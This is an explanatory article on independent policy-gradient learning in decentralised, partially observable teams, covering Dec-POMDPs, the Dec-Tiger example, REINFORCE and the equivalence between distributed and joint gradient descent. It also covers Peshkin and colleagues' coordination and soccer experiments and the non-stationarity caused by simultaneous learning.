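# Independent policy-gradient learning in decentralised, partially observable teams: how distributed gradient descent works and where it fails

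## What does each agent in a decentralised team see, control and learn from?

Distributed gradient descent (DGD) is a method for training a team of agents to cooperate when none of them can see everything. An agent here is any program that takes in observations and picks actions, such as the controller of a robot, a sensor or a network router. Each agent applies the same trial-and-error learning rule to its own behaviour, using its own observations and actions and a reward common to the whole team. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues named the method in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (2001), though "ascent" would be more accurate than "descent" because the agents learn to increase expected reward.

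Independent policy-gradient learning is a form of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn good behaviour from rewards. Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the parameters of a behaviour rule, whereas other methods first learn how much each action is worth and then pick the best one. Packet routing is a typical use. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) describes a version in which every router decides which neighbour should get each packet, and the team's aim is to keep the average transfer time low. Sending the full state of the network to every router would clog the network, so each router has to act on what it knows locally.

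### The task

The standard model of such a problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has these parts:

- a set of $n$ agents;
- a set of states $s$ of the world, with a probability distribution over the starting state;
- a set of actions for each agent, so that one action $a_i$ from every agent makes up a joint action $\mathbf{a}$;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$, which depend on the current state and joint action and on nothing earlier;
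- observation probabilities $O(\mathbf{o} \mid \mathbf{a}, s')$ for the joint observation $\mathbf{o}$, of which agent $i$ receives only its own part $o_i$;
- a reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, which yields one number per step for the whole team;
- a horizon $T$, the number of steps in the task, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards.

Each agent acts through a policy of its own, its local controller, and the collection of local controllers is the joint policy $\pi$. Its value is the expected total reward,

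$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right].$$

With a finite horizon $\gamma$ is often 1. An endless task needs $\gamma$ below 1 to keep the sum finite.

The agents have no separate channel for messages, but one can still inform another by changing something the other will observe. Oliehoek and Amato give the example of a mark on a blackboard. The agents also do not observe the reward while they act, because it can carry information about the hidden state, and in this model, agents must get all such information from their observations. The learning rule uses the reward to tune the controllers, and a trained team can run without it.

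Peshkin and colleagues framed their work as a "partially observable identical-payoff stochastic game", which is a game-theoretic name for the same kind of model. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011), a comparison of teamwork models, calls it "very similar to the DEC-POMDP model", and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, treats common-payoff games of this sort and Dec-POMDPs as the same mathematical object. One small difference is that each agent's observation in Peshkin and colleagues' game depends only on the state, while in a Dec-POMDP it may also depend on the joint action just taken. Including the last joint action in the state removes this difference.

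A single agent facing a hidden state can summarise everything it has observed as a belief, a probability for each possible state, without losing anything that matters for its decisions. Garrido-Merchán explains why this fails with two agents. To predict what will happen next, an agent must predict what its teammate will do, which depends on the teammate's history of observations, and the agent has never seen that history. A belief about the state is therefore no longer enough, and in general the agent has to use its own full history.

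### A running example: Dec-Tiger

Two agents stand in a hallway with two doors. A tiger is behind one door and treasure is behind the other, and the two arrangements are equally likely. At each step, each agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door. If both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. If either opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side, the task continues, and both agents hear a random sound that carries no information. An agent that was listening therefore cannot tell that its partner opened a door. It could tell if it saw the reward, which illustrates why agents in this model don't see it. Oliehoek and Amato give the team's rewards as follows.

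| Joint action | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |
| One listens, one opens left | −101 | +9 |
| One listens, one opens right | +9 | −101 |
| Both open left | −50 | +20 |
| Both open right | +20 | −50 |
| One opens left, the other opens right | −100 | −100 |

In Dec-Tiger, the penalty for opening the tiger's door is half as large when both agents open it together as when one opens it alone. Opening different doors brings a severe penalty wherever the tiger is. The task is therefore strongly coupled, meaning that the value of one agent's action depends heavily on what the other does at the same moment.

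Suppose both agents listen once and then each opens the door opposite the sound it heard. Both are right with probability 0.7225, both are wrong with probability 0.0225, and they open different doors with probability 0.255. The expected reward for the second step is about −12.2, which is worse than the −2 for listening again. A single controller that received both sounds could open the doors when the sounds agree and listen again when they differ, for an expected reward of about +12.8. The sounds are equally unreliable in both cases, so the gap of 25 points comes from neither agent knowing what the other heard.

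### Local controllers

Let $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ be the probability that agent $i$ picks action $a_i$ after its own history $h_i$ of actions and observations. If an agent can respond differently to every history, the number of possible policies grows rapidly with the horizon. In Dec-Tiger, a deterministic policy for one agent must fix an action for each sequence of sounds, which gives $3^7 = 2{,}187$ policies at horizon 3 and about 4.8 million pairs of policies. At horizon 4 there are more than 200 trillion pairs. *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes the worst-case time for solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP exactly as essentially doubly exponential. Practical methods restrict the form of the controller and search within it.

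The most restrictive choice is a memoryless controller, which maps the latest observation to action probabilities. It has few parameters, but Peshkin and colleagues note that the best memoryless controller can be arbitrarily worse than the best one with memory. In Dec-Tiger, its action probabilities are the same after one growl from the left as after two in a row, although the second growl is what would justify opening a door.

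A finite-state controller adds a fixed number of internal nodes. The current node determines the action probabilities, and the current node and the new observation together determine the probabilities of the next node. Three nodes per agent allow some coordination in Dec-Tiger. In the best deterministic pair of that size, one agent listens until it has heard the tiger on the left twice in a row and then opens the right door, while its partner waits for two sounds from the right and opens the left door. Oliehoek and Amato put the value of this pair at about −14.12 over an infinite horizon with a discount of 0.9, compared with −20 for listening forever.

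When the horizon is finite, an agent can also use a separate decision rule for each time step. One can picture this as a finite-state controller with nodes arranged in layers, where every transition leads from the layer for step $t$ to the layer for step $t+1$. With one node for every possible sequence of observations, the layers form a tree and can represent any deterministic policy. Layers with fewer nodes need fewer parameters but retain less of the observation history. In both cases, the number of parameters grows with the horizon.

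Current systems mostly use recurrent neural networks, which carry a vector of numbers from step to step and update it with each observation. The network learns what to keep in that vector, so nobody has to decide beforehand what the nodes should stand for.

Policy-gradient learning needs controllers that choose at random, even though every Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic. The reason is practical: a probability can change a little at a time, and a fixed choice can't. But separate random choices have a limitation, because the probability of a joint action is a product,

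$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i),$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ collects all the agents' histories. Peshkin and colleagues illustrate this with a meal. One controller picks the drink and another the food, and the ideal diet, for the sake of argument, is vodka with pickles 10% of the time and milk with cereal the other 90%. If the first controller picks vodka one time in ten and the second picks pickles one time in ten, independently, then 18% of meals are mismatched, and vodka meets pickles only 1% of the time. No other choice of the two probabilities produces the ideal mixture either.

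A shared source of randomness would solve the problem. Oliehoek and Amato call it a correlation device and compare it to a coin flip that every agent can see. Garrido-Merchán identifies a drawback: the agents then depend on a common signal while acting, so they can no longer execute their policies independently. A team with unlimited memory doesn't need to randomise, because some deterministic joint policy is already optimal. But shared randomness can raise the achievable value when each agent's memory is limited to a small controller.

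### Learning from sampled histories

The learning rule underneath DGD is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 for a single learner. Take one agent whose controller has parameters $\theta$. Let $h$ now be a complete history of one run, and $R(h)$ its total discounted reward. The value is an average over histories:

$$V(\theta) = \sum_h \Pr(h \mid \theta)\, R(h).$$

Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$. For any positive function, the derivative equals the function times the derivative of its logarithm, so

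$$\nabla V(\theta) = \sum_h \Pr(h \mid \theta)\, R(h)\, \nabla \log \Pr(h \mid \theta).$$

This is again an average over histories, and an agent can estimate an average by sampling. What remains is the derivative of $\log \Pr(h \mid \theta)$. The probability of a history is a product of two sorts of factor: the probabilities with which the environment produces observations and rewards, and the probabilities with which the controller picks actions. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain $\theta$, so their derivatives are zero, which leaves

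$$\nabla \log \Pr(h \mid \theta) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the part of the history available to the agent at step $t$. Each term on the right is a score, the derivative of the log-probability of an action with respect to the controller's parameters. The REINFORCE estimate from one run is the total reward times the summed scores:

$$\hat{g} = R(h) \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

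The agent then moves $\theta$ a small distance along $\hat{g}$. It can compute every score from its own controller and needs no model of the environment. The environment's probabilities still affect the gradient, since they help determine how often each history occurs, but the agent captures their effect by acting and recording what happens.

An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, and dropping those earlier rewards from the estimate leaves its average unchanged. Peshkin and colleagues compute this version by multiplying each reward by the scores of all actions up to that point. Amato multiplies each score by the discounted rewards from that point on, which gives the same double sum in a different order.

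The estimate is right on average, though a single sample can point the wrong way. For example, if both agents in Dec-Tiger choose uniformly at random and both happen to listen, the reward for that step is −2. Multiplying the score of listening by this negative reward lowers the probability of listening, even though −2 is much better than the average of about −46.2 under random play. Over many samples, the larger penalties for opening doors have a stronger effect and correct the error, but the agent's updates are noisy.

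The usual remedy is a baseline $b$, a quantity that the agent subtracts from the reward before multiplying by the score. With $b = -46.2$ the sample above counts as +44.2, and listening becomes more likely, as it should. Any baseline that does not depend on the chosen action leaves the average gradient alone. The action probabilities always sum to 1, so

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t)\, b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t) = b\, \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t) = 0.$$

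A common choice for $b$ is a learned estimate $\hat{V}(h_t)$ of the reward still to come. A critic takes the idea further, with a learned estimate replacing part of the sampled total as well. In a simple actor–critic method, where the "actor" is the controller, the multiplier for each score is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat{V}(h_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(h_t),$$

with $r_t$ the reward at step $t$. This compares the reward plus the predicted future with what the critic had predicted one step earlier. The agent can update after every step, whereas REINFORCE must wait for the run to end. It also escapes much of the randomness in a long sum of rewards. In exchange it inherits the critic's mistakes: an inaccurate $\hat{V}$ used in place of sampled rewards can tilt the gradient in a way that a baseline cannot.

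### Learning alone and acting alone

A critic is useful only during training, so it need not be restricted in the way the controllers are. It could take every agent's observations, or even the true state, as input. "Decentralised" can therefore describe how a team acts or how it learns, and in many methods only the acting is decentralised. Amato distinguishes the two by asking separately what the agent observes and what information its training algorithm receives.

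| Arrangement | What a controller uses when acting | What the learning rule uses |
|---|---|---|
| Central training, central execution | All agents' histories | All agents' histories and actions, shared reward |
| Central training, decentralised execution | Its own history | All agents' histories and actions, shared reward, sometimes the true state |
| Decentralised training and execution | Its own history | Its own history and actions, shared reward |

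The middle row shows the dominant approach in cooperative work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as a design principle covering many algorithms, under which the critic may use global information during training and the team discards the critic before deployment. This requires a training phase, usually in a simulator, where such information is available. DGD belongs in the bottom row. Its agents are independent learners, which treat their teammates as part of the environment, and the shared reward is each agent's only information about how the team is doing.

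Researchers do not fully agree on the boundary between the last two rows. Agents often share one set of network weights and train it on everyone's data. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) classes independent learners that do this under decentralised training. Amato does not, because agents that had to learn separately in the field could not pool their experience in a common network. Amato's classification is better for studying what an agent could learn by itself.

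Central training also has a limit that no critic can remove, because the finished controllers still act on local information. Garrido-Merchán works through a one-step case in which two rescuers each get a private signal, correct 80% of the time, about which of two doors hides a victim. The team scores 10 if both enter the right door and −10 if both enter the wrong one. A planner that saw both signals would average 6.0. If the team loses 2 points for splitting up, the best pair of separate controllers follows its signals and averages 5.36. If the penalty is 20, the best pair ignores the signals, always enters the same fixed door and averages 0. A learner that reached this second policy might seem to have failed to use its observations, but no pair of separate controllers could do better.

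## How does distributed gradient descent work, and when does it match central training?

A central computer could train a team's separate controllers by collecting every agent's records and running REINFORCE on all the parameters at once. Peshkin and colleagues call this joint gradient descent. They proved that, under certain conditions, it makes exactly the same updates as DGD, which doesn't pool the agents' records. The proof is short, but its conditions limit what the result means in practice.

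### Where the method came from

The idea of many learners following one gradient is older than DGD. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) treats each unit in a neural network with random outputs as a learning agent. After the network acts, every unit receives the same reward and adjusts its weights using only that reward and its own input and output. It ignores its effect on other units, even those it feeds directly. Williams proved that, if all units use the same learning rate, the average update still equals that rate times the gradient of the whole network's expected reward. This is already close to a theorem about teams, with agents such as robots or routers in place of the units.

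Williams mostly analysed tasks with immediate rewards, and an extension covered longer episodes, but DGD's controllers also need memory. *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1999) showed how a single agent can learn a finite-state controller by gradient. The learner keeps two running sums of scores, one for its actions and one for its moves between internal nodes. It holds its parameters fixed during a run and updates them at the end. Finding the best controller of a given size is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case, so Meuleau and colleagues settled for a local optimum, a controller that no small change improves.

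In distributed gradient descent (DGD), each team member has its own controller, with or without memory, and runs the single-agent algorithm on it.

### The algorithm for two agents

The agents have parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and use the same learning rate $\alpha$. Agent $i$ keeps two running totals, $z_i$ for the scores of its choices so far and $g_i$ for its gradient estimate. Each total has one entry per parameter. Training then goes as follows.

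1. At the start of a run, each agent sets $z_i$ and $g_i$ to zero.
2. At step $t$, each agent receives its own observation, updates its memory and draws an action from its own controller.
3. Each agent adds the score of that action to its first total, $z_i \leftarrow z_i + \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$. If its memory changes at random, it adds the score of that change too.
4. The environment responds to the joint action with a reward $r_t$. Both agents record it, and each sets $g_i \leftarrow g_i + \gamma^t r_t z_i$.
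5. The agents repeat steps 2 to 4 until the run ends, without changing their parameters.
6. Both agents update at the same moment, $\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \alpha g_i$. They discard the old records and begin a new run with the new controllers.

Step 3 has to come before step 4 because the reward depends on the action just taken. The formula in the 2000 conference version omits that action because it stops the sum of scores one step too early. In a one-step task, it would produce no learning. Peshkin and colleagues include the missing term in their corrected 2001 version.

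For a memoryless controller the bookkeeping reduces to counting. Suppose an agent stores one weight for each pair of observation and action, and picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its weight. This rule, often called softmax, keeps every probability above zero. Varshavskaya, Kaelbling and Rus, in *Efficient Distributed Reinforcement Learning Through Agreement*, give the update for a run that ends with a single reward $R$:

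$$\theta_i(o,a) \leftarrow \theta_i(o,a) + \alpha R\,\big[C_i(o,a) - N_i(o)\,\pi_i(a \mid o)\big].$$

Here $N_i(o)$ is the number of times the agent saw observation $o$, and $C_i(o,a)$ is the number of times it then took action $a$. The bracket is the number of times the agent took the action minus the number of times its policy would take it on average. Suppose an agent saw an observation ten times and took one action seven times, though its policy gave that action a probability of one half. The bracket is then $7 - 5 = 2$, so with a learning rate of 0.05, a reward of 1 would raise the action's weight for that observation by 0.1, and a reward of −1 would lower it by 0.1.

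### Why the separate updates form the joint gradient

The proof must show that the central and distributed methods learn from the same kind of data and use it in the same way.

Central and distributed training use the same controllers, so they sample joint histories from the same distribution. This holds whether one computer runs both controllers or two agents run one each.

For the updates, start from the joint policy. Since the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' own action probabilities, its logarithm is a sum:

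$$\log \pi(\mathbf{a}_t \mid \mathbf{h}_t) = \log \pi_1(a_{1,t} \mid h_{1,t}) + \log \pi_2(a_{2,t} \mid h_{2,t}).$$

Joint gradient descent needs the derivative of this sum with respect to every parameter. The second term does not contain $\theta_1$, so its derivative with respect to $\theta_1$ is zero, which leaves

$$\nabla_{\theta_1} \log \pi(\mathbf{a}_t \mid \mathbf{h}_t) = \nabla_{\theta_1} \log \pi_1(a_{1,t} \mid h_{1,t}).$$

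The right-hand side is the score that agent 1 already computes in step 3. It requires nothing that agent 2 saw or did. The same argument applies to $\theta_2$, and with more agents there are simply more terms that vanish. Since both methods multiply the scores by the same rewards, the joint gradient estimate is the agents' own estimates placed end to end:

$$\hat{g}_{\text{joint}} = (g_1, g_2).$$

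This holds for every run, not only on average. If two teams start with the same parameters, use the same learning rate and experience the same histories, they will pass through the same sequence of policies, whether a central computer or the agents themselves compute the updates. The agents' actions may still be correlated, for instance because both agents heard the same tiger. The proof only requires each agent to draw its action independently, given what it has heard.

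It may seem odd that agent 1 can follow a gradient that depends on agent 2's policy without knowing that policy. A one-step example shows where the information comes from. Two agents each choose $a$ or $b$, and the team receives +10 if they match and −10 if they differ. Agent 1 chooses $a$ with probability $p$ and agent 2 with probability $q$, so the value is

$$V = 10\,(2p-1)(2q-1), \qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial p} = 20\,(2q-1).$$

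With $q = 0.6$ the derivative is 4. Agent 1 has never heard of $q$, but when it chooses $a$ its reward averages +2, and when it chooses $b$ its reward averages −2. The scores of the two actions with respect to $p$ are $1/p$ and $-1/(1-p)$. The average of reward times score is therefore

$$p \cdot 2 \cdot \frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\cdot(-2)\cdot\frac{-1}{1-p} = 4,$$

which is the correct derivative. Agent 2's behaviour reaches agent 1 through the rewards. That takes many samples, since any one reward is either +10 or −10.

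Baxter and Bartlett (2011, first published in 2001) found the same identity for a different estimator in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*. Their algorithm suits tasks that never end and estimates the gradient of the average reward per step. It multiplies the running total of scores by a factor $\beta$ below 1 at every step, so old actions count for less and less. This biases the estimate, but when all agents receive the same reward, the estimate for the whole team is still the agents' separate estimates put together. The identity therefore holds even when the estimate is inaccurate, and agents that learn separately reproduce a central learner's estimate, including its errors.

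### Where the conditions matter

The proof multiplies both agents' scores by the same reward, but real teams often lack a shared reward signal. Varshavskaya and colleagues simulated a robot made of 15 identical modules that crawl over one another on a grid. Each module could tell which of the eight surrounding cells held other modules, and it could move into a neighbouring cell or stay put. The task was to move the whole robot to the right, but each module could measure only its own displacement. A module can therefore act well and still earn nothing because other modules block it.

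With these local rewards, DGD learned a policy little better than random in 100,000 episodes. When every module received the mean displacement of all 15 as its reward, the team learned to move. In later tests, the policies trained on local rewards became stuck in all 10 trials, compared with an average of 0.4 out of 10 for those trained on the mean. The modules could also produce a common reward by repeatedly averaging their values with their neighbours' at the end of each episode, and this worked about as well. But it requires communication during training, which the basic method was supposed to avoid.

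The same robot shows why the agents need separate parameters. The central learner in that study trained one policy for all the modules to use. If a parameter $\phi$ appears in both agents' controllers, neither term of the sum drops out:

$$\nabla_{\phi} \log \pi = \nabla_{\phi} \log \pi_1 + \nabla_{\phi} \log \pi_2.$$

Agent 1 can compute only the first term. To match the central learner, the modules had to average their counts of observations and actions as well as their rewards, and raise the learning rate to make up for the averaging. They then learned as fast as the central learner, with no significant difference at 15 modules. Pooling experience this way helps identical agents a lot, because each one benefits from what all the others have tried, but the agents are no longer learning independently.

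Peshkin and colleagues also require the agents to learn simultaneously, and suggest that the arrival of rewards might synchronise them naturally. If agent 2 changes its controller halfway through a run, the run is a sample from neither the old joint policy nor the new one. Agents could instead take turns, with fresh runs before each update. Each update would then correctly follow that agent's part of the gradient, but the team would take a different path from joint gradient descent.

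The data must also come from the current policies, because the gradient weights each history by its probability under those policies. A learner can sometimes reuse an old history by multiplying its contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. In a team, that ratio is a product with one factor for each agent:

$$\prod_t \frac{\pi_1^{\text{new}}(a_{1,t} \mid h_{1,t})}{\pi_1^{\text{old}}(a_{1,t} \mid h_{1,t})} \cdot \frac{\pi_2^{\text{new}}(a_{2,t} \mid h_{2,t})}{\pi_2^{\text{old}}(a_{2,t} \mid h_{2,t})}.$$

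Agent 1 knows how its own policy has changed, so it can compute its own factors but not agent 2's. A central learner could compute both, so distributed and central training stop being equivalent as soon as the central learner reuses old data.

### What the theorem does not claim

The theorem compares two ways of training the same separate controllers. Training a single controller that sees every agent's observations is a different problem, with a larger set of possible policies. DGD cannot match the reward such a controller could achieve in Dec-Tiger, because no pair of separate controllers can. Peshkin and colleagues state explicitly that they look for the best separate controllers, even where those are worse than the best joint one.

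Even for separate controllers, DGD's match with joint gradient descent is a weak benchmark, because joint gradient descent gains nothing from being central. It has every agent's observations but uses them only to compute each agent's score. A central trainer could also use them to build a better baseline, which would make individual updates less noisy.

Matching a central learner does not ensure that either learner reaches a good policy. Peshkin and colleagues describe DGD as guaranteed to reach a local optimum, but Varshavskaya and colleagues add that the learning rate must shrink over time. Baxter and Bartlett give the usual form of this condition, which is that the learning rates must sum to infinity while their squares sum to a finite number. The steps are then large enough in total to reach any point, and eventually small enough for the noise to average out.

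Williams was more guarded in 1992, when nobody had a general proof of convergence. One simple version of REINFORCE, which chooses between two actions, was known to always settle on one of them. It has some chance of settling on the worse one, even though its average update always favours the better one. An unlucky run of samples can make the better action so rare that the learner never returns to it.

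### A coordination game with a safe option

Peshkin and colleagues first tested DGD on a two-step game devised by Craig Boutilier. At the first step, only agent 1's choice matters. Agent 1 can take a safe branch, where the team receives +5 whatever the agents do next, or a risky branch. On the risky branch, both agents choose between $a$ and $b$, and the team receives +10 if they match and −10 if they differ. Both agents can see which branch they are on, so the game tests coordination without partial observability.

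The team should take the risky branch and always match, for a payoff of 10. Early in training, though, the risky branch looks bad. Let $x$ be the probability that agent 1 takes it, with $p$ and $q$ the probabilities of choosing $a$ there, as before. All payoffs arrive at the same step, so discounting only rescales them, and the value is proportional to

$$V = 10x\,(2p-1)(2q-1) + 5(1-x).$$

If every choice starts near 50–50, the risky branch is worth about 0 and the safe one 5. The derivative with respect to $x$ is then about −5, so agent 1 learns to avoid the risky branch. The derivative with respect to $p$ is $20x(2q-1)$. If agent 2 leans slightly towards $a$, agent 1 learns to lean the same way, which in turn leads agent 2 to lean further towards $a$. But the factor $x$ slows this process, because the agents learn to match only when they visit the risky branch, and they visit it less and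 less often.

The experiment used a learning rate of 0.003 and a discount factor of 0.99. In the sample run that Peshkin and colleagues plotted, the team did drift towards the safe branch at first but later recovered. They explain the recovery by the softmax rule, under which $x$ can approach zero but never reach it. The team therefore still visits the risky branch occasionally, and on those visits agent 2 is rewarded for committing to one action. By the formula above, the risky branch becomes the better choice once $(2p-1)(2q-1)$ exceeds one half. If the agents are equally committed, each has to choose the same action at least about 85% of the time. From then on, the gradient pushes $x$ up and the agents get more practice at matching, which increases their commitment further.

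All 10 runs ended with a value close to 10, and the plots cover only 500 trials. This is a good result for agents that never communicate, although only three probabilities matter in this game. The recovery depended on the agents learning to match before visits to the risky branch became too rare. With a larger penalty for mismatches, agent 1 would leave that branch faster, and the agents would have less time to learn to match.

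### Soccer with a limited view

The second experiment did involve partial observability. Two learning agents played soccer on a 6 by 5 grid against one opponent with a fixed strategy, in a game adapted from one by Michael Littman. The learners started at random positions in the right half of the field and the opponent started in the left half. Each player was equally likely to start with the ball. A player could move in four directions, stay, or pass the ball, which reached the teammate at the next step. Moves took effect in random order. If a player tried to enter an occupied cell, the move failed and the ball went to the player already there. A goal ended the game with a reward of +1 or −1.

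Each DGD agent observed only who had the ball and whether each of the four adjacent cells was open, occupied or outside the field. It did not observe its own position, and its controller was memoryless.

For comparison, Peshkin and colleagues trained a central controller by Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. One version received the full state of the game, and the other received both agents' local observations, which is more than either DGD agent had. The opponent played one of three strategies: moving at random, chasing the ball and rushing to score, or guarding its own goal. The learning curves cover 400,000 games and are averaged over 10 runs.

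With the full state, Q-learning seemed to find the best joint policy, as theory predicts when the opponent's strategy is fixed. It learned slowly against the random opponent, probably because random play leads to many more positions and tabular Q-learning has to learn each one separately. With only the local observations, it reached a good policy in some runs and a bad one in others. The DGD agents did considerably better than Q-learning did with local observations, although each agent had less information.

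The soccer results support using policy gradients instead of Q-learning when agents see only part of the state. They don't show that learning separately is better than learning centrally, because the two methods differed in more than who did the learning. The Q-learner ended with a fixed action for each observation, while the DGD agents could choose at random, which often helps an agent that cannot tell two situations apart. Peshkin and colleagues attribute the difference in results to this and to the known unreliability of Q-learning when the state is hidden. A fairer test of decentralisation would have trained a central controller by policy gradient on both agents' observations, but they do not report one.

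To test whether the agents were cooperating, Peshkin and colleagues removed the pass action and retrained them. Performance fell significantly against the goal-guarding and ball-chasing opponents but did not change against the random one, where running straight for the goal was probably enough. The agents had therefore learned to cooperate, at least in a simple way. Since they did not know where the goal was, they probably passed whenever an opponent blocked them.

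Controllers with four internal nodes did not perform appreciably better than memoryless ones in this game, though Peshkin and colleagues expected memory to matter on a larger field with more players. They used the four-node controllers in a two-against-two game, where one opponent chased the ball and the other guarded the goal. The full state space of that game was so large that even storing the Q-learning table was difficult, so they compared DGD only with the limited-view Q-learner. DGD was again considerably more successful.

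The least encouraging result came from informal trials against larger teams, each with one goal-guarding player and a growing number of ball-chasers. With more than two ball-chasers, the DGD agents learned to rush to their own goal and usually stay there for good. This may have been sensible, because a team that cannot score can still avoid the −1 for conceding by blocking its goal, and that may be the best an outnumbered team can do. Or it may have been a poor local optimum, which the agents reached because attacking failed so often early in training that they stopped trying it. Peshkin and colleagues could not tell which, because computing the optimal policy was impractical even for the smaller game.

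Peshkin's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning by Policy Search* (2003), later applied policy-gradient methods to simulated packet routing in a telecommunication network. In the original paper, the four authors did not know whether the gradient would remain strong enough to drive the search in such larger tasks, or whether local optima would become a serious problem.

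## In what sense do the other learners make an agent's problem non-stationary?

An independent learner treats its teammates as part of its environment, so its environment changes as they learn. This non-stationarity is a standard objection to independent learning. But the agents in distributed gradient descent (DGD) also jointly follow the gradient of one fixed function, the team's value. Whether the teammates' learning does any damage depends on how much the agents change their policies at once and how old their information is.

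### One agent's effective environment

Suppose for now that every agent sees the full state. Write $a_{-i}$ for the actions of agent $i$'s teammates and $\pi_{-i}$ for their policies. Averaging over what the teammates might do gives agent $i$ a single-agent problem with its own transition and reward functions:

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}),$$

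$$R_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, R(s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

*ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026) calls this agent $i$'s reduced problem. The rules of the task, $P$ and $R$, never change, but $\pi_{-i}$ appears in both formulas, so $T_i$ and $R_i$ change whenever a teammate learns. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) calls this non-stationarity. Most single-agent algorithms assume that these functions stay the same.

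When agents see only part of the state, the average must also cover the teammates' histories. Amato describes the result as a single-agent problem whose hidden state is the true state plus the histories of all the other agents. This problem may be hard, but its rules stay the same as long as the teammates keep their policies.

Dec-Tiger shows both functions changing. If agent 1 and its partner always listen, the reward is −2 and agent 1 hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. If the partner learns to open a random door half the time, listening earns −24 on average. The sound is then correct only 67.5% of the time, because each opened door replaces the informative sound with a random one. Agent 1 has to relearn both the average reward for listening and how reliable the sound is.

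### The joint objective stays where it is

A smaller example makes it possible to follow the learning exactly. Two agents each choose left or right, once, and the team earns 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they match. Agent 1 chooses left with probability $p$ and agent 2 with probability $q$, so

$$V(p,q) = p(1-q) + q(1-p).$$

For agent 1, left is worth $1-q$ and right is worth $q$. At $q = 0.4$, left is better, by 0.6 to 0.4. If agent 2's learning then moves $q$ to 0.8, right becomes better, by 0.8 to 0.2, even though the rules of the game have not changed.

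One can picture $V$ as a fixed surface above a square, with $p$ along one side and $q$ along the other. Agent 1 can change only $p$, so it experiences only the slice of the surface at the current $q$. When agent 2 learns, $q$ changes and agent 1 moves to a different slice.

The slope of the current slice, $\partial V/\partial p = 1 - 2q$, is agent 1's part of the joint gradient. Non-stationarity therefore doesn't contradict the equivalence proof, because with fresh data from the current policies, each agent estimates the correct slope at that moment. If all the agents then take a small enough step along the exact gradient, $V$ rises unless the gradient is zero.

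Papoudakis and colleagues illustrate non-stationarity with repeated rock-paper-scissors, in which each player keeps adapting to the other's latest favourite move. Opponents can cycle forever, even with small steps, because they climb different functions. Teammates climb the same function, so with exact gradients they can cycle only if their steps are too large or their information is out of date.

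### Steps that are too long

Suppose the game starts at $p = q = 0.4$, where $V = 0.48$ and each agent's slope is 0.2. To keep the arithmetic simple, the agents adjust the probabilities directly, with a step size of 2. If agent 1 moves alone, $p$ rises to 0.8 and $V$ rises to 0.56. If agent 2 moves alone, $q$ rises to 0.8 and $V$ rises by the same amount. But if both move, they reach $p = q = 0.8$ and $V$ falls to 0.32, even though either agent's move would have raised $V$ if the other had stayed put.

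For this game the change in value has an exact formula:

$$\Delta V = (1-2q)\,\Delta p + (1-2p)\,\Delta q - 2\,\Delta p\,\Delta q.$$

Here that is $0.08 + 0.08 - 0.32 = -0.16$. The agents' gradients account for the two gains but not for the last term, an interaction that appears only when both agents move. In a general task, the mixed second derivatives of $V$ with respect to different agents' parameters produce this kind of interaction, and they tend to be large in strongly coupled tasks. The interaction term shrinks faster than the gains as the steps get shorter. In this example, a joint step raises $V$ if the step size is below 1 and lowers it if the step size is above 1.

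Repeating the step of size 2 makes the result worse. If the agents cut their probabilities off at 0 and 1, both next choose right every time, then both choose left every time, and they keep alternating forever with a value of 0.

A central computer running joint gradient descent with the same step size would make the same updates and overshoot too, so decentralisation in itself does not cause the overshooting. However, a central computer could estimate the effect of the combined step before taking it, whereas each separate agent has access only to its own half of the step.

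Short steps cause a smaller problem here. If both agents start with equal probabilities, exact gradients lead them to 0.5, where $V = 0.5$ and the slopes vanish. In practice, sampling noise will make their probabilities differ slightly, and the gradient then enlarges the difference until they make opposite choices.

Some algorithms go further than a long gradient step and replace a policy with the best response to the teammates' current policies. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which the team earns 0 if both agents choose action 0, 2 if exactly one chooses action 1, and −1 if both do. If each agent initially chooses 0 more than 60% of the time, each one's best response is 1, so both switch to 1 and the team earns −1, the worst outcome in the game. Matsunaga and colleagues describe a similar game with a penalty of −10, in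 which the agents then switch back and never settle.

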